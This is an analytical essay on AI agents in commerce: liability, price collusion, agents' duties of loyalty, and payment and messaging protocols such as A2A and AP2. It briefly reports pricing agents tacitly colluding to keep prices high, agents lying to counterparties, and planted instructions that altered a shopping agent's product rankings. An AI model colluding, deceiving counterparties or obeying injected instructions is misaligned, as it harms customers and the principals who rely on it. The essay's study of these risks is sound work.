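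The answers to Kolt's questions about prevention and resources depend on who had the information. If all three companies rent their agents from one supplier, that supplier can see all 45 vans and limit their number, so the claim against it is the strongest. If they use different suppliers, perhaps nobody knew the total. The bridge's owner might then have been best able to prevent the damage, by putting up a sign, though it would seem harsh to leave the owner with the whole bill because other people's software had found the bridge.

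One could make the companies share the damage whether or not they were careless. Suppose there are two companies, and sending vans another way costs €2,000. Sharing the damage gives both companies a reason to avoid the bridge, but it doesn't settle which of them should spend the €2,000 to do so.

| Company 1 | Company 2 | Costs without liability | Costs with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| bridge | bridge | €0, €0 | €4,500, €4,500 |
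| bridge | detour | €0, €2,000 | €0, €2,000 |
| detour | bridge | €2,000, €0 | €2,000, €0 |
| detour | detour | €2,000, €2,000 | €2,000, €2,000 |

*Company 1's cost comes first in each pair. The bridge's owner pays any damage for which the companies aren't liable.*

Without liability, both companies use the bridge. If they share liability equally, each prefers to take the detour when the other uses the bridge, but would rather the other took the detour. The liability rule therefore creates a game of Chicken. The rule works well if the agents can agree to take turns, and less well if each expects the other to give way.

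Kolt uses cases of harm to outsiders to argue that aligning one agent with one person is too narrow a goal. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* describes a proposal for "Law-Following AIs", which would refuse to act illegally even if their principals told them to. Such agents wouldn't have saved the bridge, because every trip was legal. Kolt also supports proposals to improve accountability by giving agents identifiers and logging their activities. These might have done more, because the bridge's owner could have found out whose vans were involved and asked the companies to change their routes before the bridge failed.

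### High prices that nobody asked for

In the pricing experiments with language models, competing agents kept prices high without being told to collude and without exchanging messages. If shops' agents do the same, the prices count as the shops' own, and an owner who told an agent to earn as much as possible authorised it to choose them. Even so, the customers' claim is weak, because the shops have not agreed on prices, at least in the ordinary sense. American and European competition law prohibits such agreements between competitors, but it generally allows a seller to watch a rival's prices and respond to them independently.

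This gap exists partly for practical reasons. If a court forbade sellers to respond to each other's prices, a shopkeeper would find it hard to know how to obey. An order is easier to write for software, because the court can specify which data a pricing agent may use or how often it may change a price.

The sellers are the obvious people to penalise, since they keep the profit. In the earlier example, high prices earned each seller an extra €40 a week. If a regulator detects one case in four, the penalty has to be at least €160 for each week of high prices to cancel that gain on average. That would be severe for an owner whose prompt looked innocent, and the regulator would also have to estimate a competitive price that nobody has observed. It would be fairer to penalise a seller who keeps using an agent after learning what it does.

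Developers and deployers can discover the problem more easily by running a pricing agent against copies of itself in a simulated market, as the experimenters did. One test can protect the customers of thousands of shops. The platform can see every seller's prices and notice when they stop responding to costs, but it may earn a commission on each sale, which gives it less reason to look.

Another California law of 2025, AB 325, covers pricing algorithms that several businesses share and that use competitors' data. It prohibits businesses from using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an anticompetitive agreement, and from coercing others to follow its prices. It probably wouldn't cover two agents that separately learn not to undercut each other. Kolt names collusion between agents as a problem for policymakers but doesn't propose a rule. For now, customers may be able to find out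 who set the prices but not get compensation from anyone.

### Loyalty to one side and honesty to the other

A human agent must not secretly profit from the principal's deal, help the other side, compete with the principal or misuse confidential information. Kolt sees only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue their own interests, but notes that profit-making companies build them. Meta plans to take a fee from the seller through Muse. A buyer would expect a human broker to disclose such a fee.

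Kolt discusses several ways to adapt these duties to machines. The law could require an agent to tell its user about possible conflicts of interest and keep the user's information private. It could also presume that an agent is disloyal until somebody shows how its actions served the user. Under that presumption, a Muse user wouldn't have to prove that Meta's fee had influenced a recommendation, which would be nearly impossible from outside the company.

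The agent owes the other side much less. It may keep Ana's limit secret and argue for a high price, but it should not tell Ben that a rusty chain is new. Under the English law that Kolt cites, agents are expected to act honestly towards third parties as well as principals. Tests of loyalty can miss dishonesty towards the other side. Liu treats making no false factual claims as one of an agent's duties, but neither the main score nor the other published results cover whether the agents' claims to the other side were true, so an agent that lied to get a refund could still have counted as a success.

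*AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish account, cites an October 2026 Financial Times report that Anthropic had consulted law firms on whether an agent should also care if the result is fair. The company reportedly asked how lawyers pursue a client's interests while respecting that the outcome should be reasonable. Anthropic is also studying "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other, 凤凰网 reports. The information comes from unnamed people who know the company's thinking, and Anthropic declined to comment. The company has reportedly explored having users sign a document that sets out the agent's task and rules, which Colliander compares to a power of attorney.

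An agent can show concern for the other side without doing much worse for its principal. In Project Swap, Anthropic told half of the 201 participants' agents to be ruthless and the other half to help everyone else get a book they liked too. Colliander reports that the ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. But it is easier to be generous when trading books, because people value them differently. When Ana and Ben bargain over a price, every euro one of them gains comes from the other. If Ana's agent could get €200 but settles for the midpoint of €185, she loses €15 for the sake of fairness. Some people would be happy to do that, but an agent that does it without telling her is giving away her money.

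### One company on both sides

Kolt considers the case where a buyer's agent and a seller's agent come from the same company. Agency law lets one agent act for several principals if they all consent, but getting informed consent from millions of users would be impractical. The law can also require impartiality, as it does of a trustee with several beneficiaries. That works better for dividing an inheritance than for bargaining, where each side wants someone to represent its interests.

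The most obvious danger is a leak. Liu tested the effect of one on a simple rule-based agent that normally obtained 70 per cent of the available gain. When the agent added one sentence stating its principal's limit, its gain fell to zero. If Ben's agent learned that Ana would accept €150, it could keep the entire €70 gain for Ben. Separate virtual machines help to prevent such leaks, much as a law firm may keep two teams from sharing files.

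But keeping the agents apart doesn't make them equally effective. In Liang and Xu's experiment, where each model bargained for both sides, some companies' models favoured buyers and others favoured sellers. A company whose model favours buyers lets down all the sellers who use it, even if it reveals no secrets and nobody intended the bias. The company may also sell one side a better model. In Project Deal, better models got better prices, mostly at the other person's expense. If both people are customers, the company is charging one of them for an advantage over the other.

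The company could instead act openly as a mediator, collecting both limits and setting the price halfway between them. With honest reports of €150 and €220, the price would be €185. But Ana could raise it to €200 by reporting €180, and Ben could lower it by reporting less than €220. If she reported €190 and he reported €180, there would be no sale. Mediation would remove the conflict of loyalty, but the users would have to bargain through the limits they report.

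Outside tests could at least reveal a bias. Colliander reports that Anthropic's researchers compare AI agents with American stockbrokers, who must look for the best available price and pass licensing exams. They suggest that agents may need similar certification and a test of whether they have understood their clients. An examiner could also have one model bargain for both Ana and Ben hundreds of times. If the average price were €165 instead of €185, sellers would know that the model tends to favour buyers. An average of €185 would be weaker evidence of good service, because two equally careless agents could also produce it.

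## What a protocol between agents must carry

Certification can show how a model bargains on average, but if Ben disputes a particular purchase, somebody has to show what he authorised, whom his agent dealt with and what the two sides agreed. Agents can supply that evidence only if they follow a common protocol.

Suppose Ben gives up on Ana's bicycle and decides to buy a used one from a shop. He tells his agent to spend at most €220 and to use only shops that accept returns. The agent finds three suitable bicycles at two shops, and Ben approves the list. Overnight, his agent and one shop's agent agree on a price of €185. The bicycle arrives with a cracked frame, and Ben wants his money back.

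Three protocols cover parts of this story. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data, such as Ben's calendar or a shop's stock list. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, lets agents find each other and exchange messages. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced that September, adds signed evidence of what a user has allowed an agent to buy.

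A2A reached version 1.0 in March 2026, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). AP2 is at version 0.2, and Google has donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure logins. Older articles about AP2 describe "intent" and "cart" mandates, but version 0.2 replaced these, according to FARIGATE, which supplies software that checks mandates.

| Step | What somebody has to show | What covers it |
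|---|---|---|
| Instruction | what Ben allowed, in a form that software can check | AP2's open mandates |
| Identity | which agent is answering and who runs it | A2A's Agent Card, in part |
| Principal | that the agent acts for Ben | AP2, for purchases only |
| Offers | what each side proposes | A2A carries the messages |
| Acceptance | that both sides agreed to the same terms | AP2's closed checkout mandate |
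| Payment | that Ben allowed this payment for this purchase | AP2's payment mandate |
| Record | what the shop and the payment company did | AP2's receipts |
| Redress | who bears the loss | none of the three |

Agents use MCP at several of these steps, whenever they have to look something up or use a tool. Because MCP is a shared standard, each kind of agent and each tool needs only one adapter. Ten kinds of agent and a hundred tools therefore need 110 adapters, instead of up to 1,000 separate connections.

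### From an instruction to a mandate

The shop can't check an agent's actions against a sentence that Ben typed to the agent. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, argue that ordinary language is also too ambiguous to be the only limit on an agent, and that an attacker may trick a model into ignoring it. They propose that a language model translate the instruction into structured rules, which the user checks and ordinary software enforces. They recommend starting with limits on resources, such as which card or website the agent may use, because software can list and block these even if somebody has tricked the model. A task such as "find me a good bicycle" is much harder to define.

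AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* applies a similar idea to shopping. Ben's agent drafts two mandates. The checkout mandate limits what it may buy and from whom, and the payment mandate limits the amount, the payee, the card and the date. Ben approves both on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls, and adds a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. The mandates are still "open" because the agent hasn't chosen a purchase. They contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copied them couldn't use them without the agent's private key.

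Ben's €220 limit becomes a number in AP2, but the protocol has no standard constraint for "accepts returns", so his agent has to turn that condition into a list of shops. Ben has to trust that it read the shops' return policies correctly. Developers can add new constraints if they specify exactly how software should test them.

Even a number can be misread. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines a price limit in whole cents, so €220 is 22000, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50. A developer who followed the example would write Ben's €220 limit as 220, and a payment company that followed the definition would read it as €2.20.

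### Finding the shop and proving who is who

A shop that uses A2A publishes an Agent Card at a standard address on its website. The card gives the shop agent's name, skills and points of contact, and Ben's agent uses the first kind of connection listed there that it supports. According to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, every request must state its A2A version, because the other side will treat a request without one as version 0.3.

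Version 1.0 lets the shop sign its card, so Ben's agent can detect a forgery. But both the signature and the name of the organisation behind the agent are optional, according to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*. An agent can therefore comply with A2A without proving who runs it. A valid signature shows only that the holder of a certain key issued the card, not that the shop sells good bicycles.

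The shop, in turn, may want to know whether Ben's agent really acts for anyone. It can't tell from the agent's behaviour, since the same prompt can lead a model to act differently each time, as *AI Identity* (2026) points out. South and colleagues build on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind buttons such as "log in with Google". They use three tokens:

- The user's ID token identifies Ben. It is the same kind that he uses for ordinary logins.
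- The agent-ID token identifies his agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- The delegation token states what the agent may do for Ben and when that permission expires. Ben signs it.

The delegation token refers to the other two through hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the original. The shop can check with Ben's login provider that both identities are valid and that Ben hasn't withdrawn his permission. Two agents can also check each other this way. In one of South and colleagues' examples, a hospital's agent sends a patient's claim to an insurer's agent. Without such checks, an impostor could pose as the hospital and file false claims. They noted in early 2025 that MCP provided communication and some access control, but not this whole chain from person to agent.

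*Infrastructure for AI Agents* would also give an ID to each running instance of an agent, because two copies of one model can have different users and instructions. The ID could carry certificates about, for example, how the agent handles confidential information. These certificates are reliable only if the certifier checks what it certifies. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often didn't check them, and one study found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it.

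### Agreeing and paying

An A2A conversation is organised around a task, which moves through states such as "submitted", "working", "input required" and "completed". The agents can bargain inside the task, but A2A treats "€185 is my final offer" like any other message. The A2A specification also describes agents as potentially opaque, which means they can work together without seeing each other's memory or internal workings. This helps Ben's agent keep his limit secret. It also means A2A doesn't provide the mutual code-reading that a program equilibrium requires.

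Once the agents agree, the shop writes and signs a checkout listing the bicycle, the price and the terms. Ben's agent then "closes" the two mandates by filling in the actual purchase and signing with its own key. Both closed mandates contain a hash of the shop's signed checkout, so if anybody changed the price from €185 to €215, the hashes would no longer match.

The shop's software checks that the bicycle and the shop are on Ben's list. The company that holds his card details checks that €185 is within his limit and releases a payment code for this purchase only. The shop's payment processor then checks that the code belongs to this checkout. These checks must run in ordinary code, even where a language model handles the conversation. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably stop attackers from planting instructions in what a model reads, so they treat every agent, including the user's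 own, as a potential attacker.

Having two mandates also protects Ben's bargaining position. His €220 limit is in the payment mandate, which goes to the payment companies after the agents have settled the price. The shop gets only the checkout mandate. However, AP2 lets one company play several roles, so a shop that processes its own payments could learn that Ben would have paid €220 and use this the next time he needs a bicycle.

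Ben's agent may negotiate with both shops at once, but it must not buy from both. AP2 forbids an agent to reuse a mandate until it has a receipt showing that the earlier attempt failed. Payment companies may reject overlapping purchases, but AP2 doesn't require them to, so Ben relies partly on his agent's software to follow the rule, even though AP2 tells everyone else to distrust the agent. *Provable Authority* (2026) cites work that makes AP2 mandates strictly single-use, and proposes a protocol that reserves the money against the user's limit before each purchase goes through.

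None of this helps if the two sides use different standards. OpenAI and Stripe have an Agentic Commerce Protocol, and Visa has a Trusted Agent Protocol for identifying agents to shops. According to *AP2 mandates*, part of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which handles shopping steps such as checkout, AP2 is active under UCP only if both sides declare support for it. The companies face a coordination problem like the ones their agents face. Each does better if everyone uses the same standard, but may prefer its own.

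### The record and the cracked frame

After the sale, the shop signs a receipt for the checkout and the payment processor signs one for the payment. Each receipt contains the hash of the corresponding mandate. Anyone who has both mandates and both receipts can show what Ben allowed, what the shop offered and whether the payment went through.

This record is good evidence about authority and shows what the shop promised. It doesn't show whether the frame was cracked when the bicycle arrived, which is Ben's complaint. Suppose the shop's agent wrote during the talks that the frame was undamaged, but the signed checkout says only "used city bicycle". Ben would then need the A2A conversation to prove that the shop made that claim, and AP2 doesn't include the conversation in its evidence. His agent should have insisted on putting the claim into the checkout. AP2 also leaves others to decide how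 long to keep the records and how to resolve a dispute.

AP2's mandates also don't protect a person whose agent is selling for them. If Ana told her agent to refuse anything below €150 for her bicycle and the agent sold it for €120, AP2 would record the buyer's permission to pay €120 but not Ana's instruction, because it has no mandate from a seller to the seller's agent.

A fully authorised purchase can still be a bad choice. *SoK* (2026) points out that payment protocols protect the agreed terms but not the process that led to them. It cites an experiment in which planted instructions changed how an AP2 shopping prototype ranked products. If such instructions made Ben's agent choose a €215 bicycle over a better one at €165, every signature would be valid, though the spending limit would cap his loss.

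*Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes recovering money after a mistake through rollbacks, which reverse an agent's actions much as banks reverse fraudulent card payments. Shops may resist rollbacks, because frequent reversals make sales hard to predict. Users might also watch their agents less carefully if mistakes cost them nothing. A deductible, as in insurance, could help keep users careful. If Ben had to pay the first €20 of any reversed purchase, he would still have a reason to read the list before going to bed. Rollbacks can't undo some harm, such as an injury from riding the bicycle.

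### Rules of the game

A protocol can deliver every message and verify every signature without leading to a good result. In Magentic Marketplace, for instance, answering first gives an advantage. Delivering all the offers at the same moment would remove that advantage without changing the messages.

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes how stock traders spent heavily to be microseconds faster than their rivals, and how some exchanges removed that advantage by processing orders in batches. But making orders wait can also make a market work less well. When Taiwan's exchange switched from frequent batches to continuous trading in 2020, the shares of small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and their prices more accurate.

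According to Aldridge, the missing layer of agent commerce is a rule that determines who gets what. MCP lets an agent reach a resource, and newer standards let it pay in digital currency or look up another agent's reputation. No standard, including A2A and AP2, specifies who gets the resource when several agents want it.

An auction is one such rule. Suppose three agents want the same bicycle, which is worth €220 to Ben, €180 to the second principal and €150 to the third. If the winner pays their own bid, Ben's agent has to guess how low it can bid and still win. A bid of €170 might get the bicycle for €50 less than it is worth to Ben, or lose it. If the winner instead pays the second-highest bid, his agent can bid the full €220, win and pay €180.

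Bidding €200 would have led to the same result here. But if the best rival had bid €210, Ben would have missed a bicycle that he could have had for €10 less than it was worth to him. Bidding €240 makes a difference only if a rival bids between €220 and €240, and then he pays too much. His bid affects whether he wins but not what he pays, so in a single auction he can never gain by misreporting his value. (As Kolumbus and Nisan found, this can change when agents learn over many auctions.)

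The buyers also have to trust whoever runs the auction. A shop that sees Ben's bid could invent a rival bid of €219 and charge him that. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) sets out the rules of this auction as a set of A2A messages. Each bidder submits a hash of their bid and later reveals the bid itself, so nobody can change a bid after seeing the others. But the format also sends the bid to the auctioneer at the start, so a dishonest auctioneer could still cheat. Sending only the hash at first would be safer. Even then, the shop could enter many bids under false names and reveal only the one just below Ben's. Preventing this requires verified identities, or deposits that bidders lose if they don't reveal their bids.

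### What happened when models played by the rules

Albayaydh and Zhao also built software that sits between two agents and checks each message against the rules before delivering it. For example, it sends back an offer that misses the deadline. They tested it with two small models from Meta in a negotiation over two goods, with 100 units of each. One agent valued the first good at 2 points a unit and the second at 1, and the other agent had the opposite values. If each agent takes all of the good it values more, the two get 400 points in total. If they split both goods evenly, they get 300, or 75 per cent of the maximum.

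| Model | Free conversation | Fixed message format | Fixed format with checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.3% (10.2) | 75.8% (15.2) | 78.2% (8.3) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76.1% (9.3) | 83.5% (6.6) | 82.8% (5.8) |

*Average share of the highest possible total in negotiations that reached agreement. The standard deviation, in brackets, shows how much results varied. Each cell covers 30 attempts.*

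The agents reached agreement every time with the fixed format, but free conversation also ended in agreement at least nine times in ten. When Albayaydh and Zhao read the smaller model's three apparent failures, they found that two were deals their software had missed. Only Llama 4 Scout clearly found better trades with the format. Checking made the smaller model's results more consistent, though partly by undoing variation that the format had introduced. For Llama 4 Scout, the change in variation is so small that it could be due to chance. The checker can't catch manipulation that obeys the format, such as a false claim about another buyer.

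In the auction, one bidder valued the item at 90 and the others at 65 and 40. The first bidder won every time with both models. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials, while Llama 3.1 8B did so once and otherwise bid between 75 and 100. Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that a rule that rewards honesty doesn't automatically make a model honest. They are right, but the inaccurate bids did no harm here, since any bid above 65 would have won at the same price if the others were honest. A bid of 75 would have lost to a rival's bid of 85. Larger and newer models may well bid more accurately.

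The way an auction collects bids could matter too. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) notes that people often bid wrongly in sealed second-price auctions but do better when a price rises on a clock and they only have to decide when to drop out. The winner and the price should be the same in both versions. A protocol designer might therefore get more honest bids by changing the questions agents have to answer, without changing the rule that determines the winner and the price.

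### When no rule is good enough

Auctions work well with one seller and several buyers. A deal between Ana and Ben is harder, because each has a secret limit that could affect the price. In 1983, as Aldridge recounts, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no rule for such a deal can always have all of these properties:

- The sale happens whenever it would benefit both sides.
- Both sides do best by reporting honestly.
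- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody outside has to add money.

The theorem applies when the limits are independent and neither side can be sure beforehand that a sale is worthwhile. Setting the price halfway between two reported limits rewards lying, as Ana's €180 report showed. A platform could instead fix the price at €185 before anyone reports. Neither side would then gain by lying, but if Ana's true limit were €190, she wouldn't sell, even though Ben would pay €220.

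The problem shrinks as more people trade. Suppose three buyers will pay up to €220, €200 and €170 for similar bicycles, and three sellers want at least €150, €160 and €165. All three sales are worthwhile. A rule by the economist Preston McAfee cancels the least valuable one, between the €170 buyer and the €165 seller. The other buyers each pay €170, the other sellers each get €165, and the platform keeps the difference. The people who trade can't improve their own price by lying, because the excluded pair sets it. Cancelling the third sale loses only €5 of the €115 total gain from trade. A protocol that brings many buyers and sellers together can therefore remove the incentive to lie while losing little of the gain from trade, which no protocol for two agents can guarantee.

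Sometimes a seller doesn't want to allocate by price, for instance when a shop releases ten popular headphones to ten customers. Aldridge proposes a rule in which each agent reports only how much its principal cares about features such as sound and battery life. In one simulation, the rule achieved 99.1 per cent of the highest possible total value, but one customer did worse than in a random draw and could have gained by misreporting. Only 22 of 100 random markets passed the rule's own test of whether it could leave everyone better off than a random draw. The main obstacle is that if all customers rank the products in the same order, one of them has to get the worst product.

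### Secrecy, identity and power

A signed mandate, like a prompt, is not a credible commitment on its own. If Ben signs a limit of €170 and his agent shows it, the shop can verify that the agent may not currently pay more, but Ben could sign a new mandate for €220 in the morning. To bind himself, he would need somebody to stop him, such as a card company that agrees to refuse any higher limit for a week. When the agent shows the limit, the shop also learns exactly how much to ask for, as it would from a prompt.

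*Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that make payments automatically under terms the other side can read. They could enforce some of the promises that token games require, but only if the program has a reliable source for facts the blockchain can't verify, such as whether a bicycle frame is cracked.

Collecting evidence for a later dispute has a different drawback, because it exposes information about the user. AP2 limits this by requiring agents to reveal to each recipient only the constraints it needs. The shop that sells Ben his bicycle doesn't see the other two shops on his list, and the trusted surface can add decoy entries so that the shop can't count them. Identity is harder to hide, because with OpenID Connect one login provider may see every shop that Ben's agent visits. South and colleagues discuss signed credentials that don't rely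 on a single provider and let the agent reveal only some facts about Ben, but the tools for renewing and cancelling these credentials are less mature.

An intermediary could also hold Ben's identity and reveal it only for a good reason, much as a vehicle registry links number plates to drivers, but somebody would have to decide which reasons are good enough. A permanent agent ID helps shops learn whether an agent keeps its promises, but also how quickly it gives in when bargaining. Ben could use a new ID for every purchase, but then his agent would never build a good reputation.

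A marketplace could solve several of these problems. It could verify both sides, run the auction and hold Ben's €185 until he confirms that the bicycle is sound. It would be a practical version of the mediator in game theory, with the power to enforce the agents' agreements. But it would also see everyone's prices, charge fees, judge disputes and decide who may trade. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that companies may design protocols to serve their own financial interests, for example by making it hard for agents to block advertisements.

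Open standards make it easier to leave such a company, but they don't prevent one company from filling every role. AP2 allows a single firm to fill all five of its roles, from shopping agent to payment processor. It also allows the agent's supplier to sign the mandates with its own key instead of the user's. If Ben then said he had approved €180, not €220, the main evidence against him would be a signature from the company whose agent he was complaining about.
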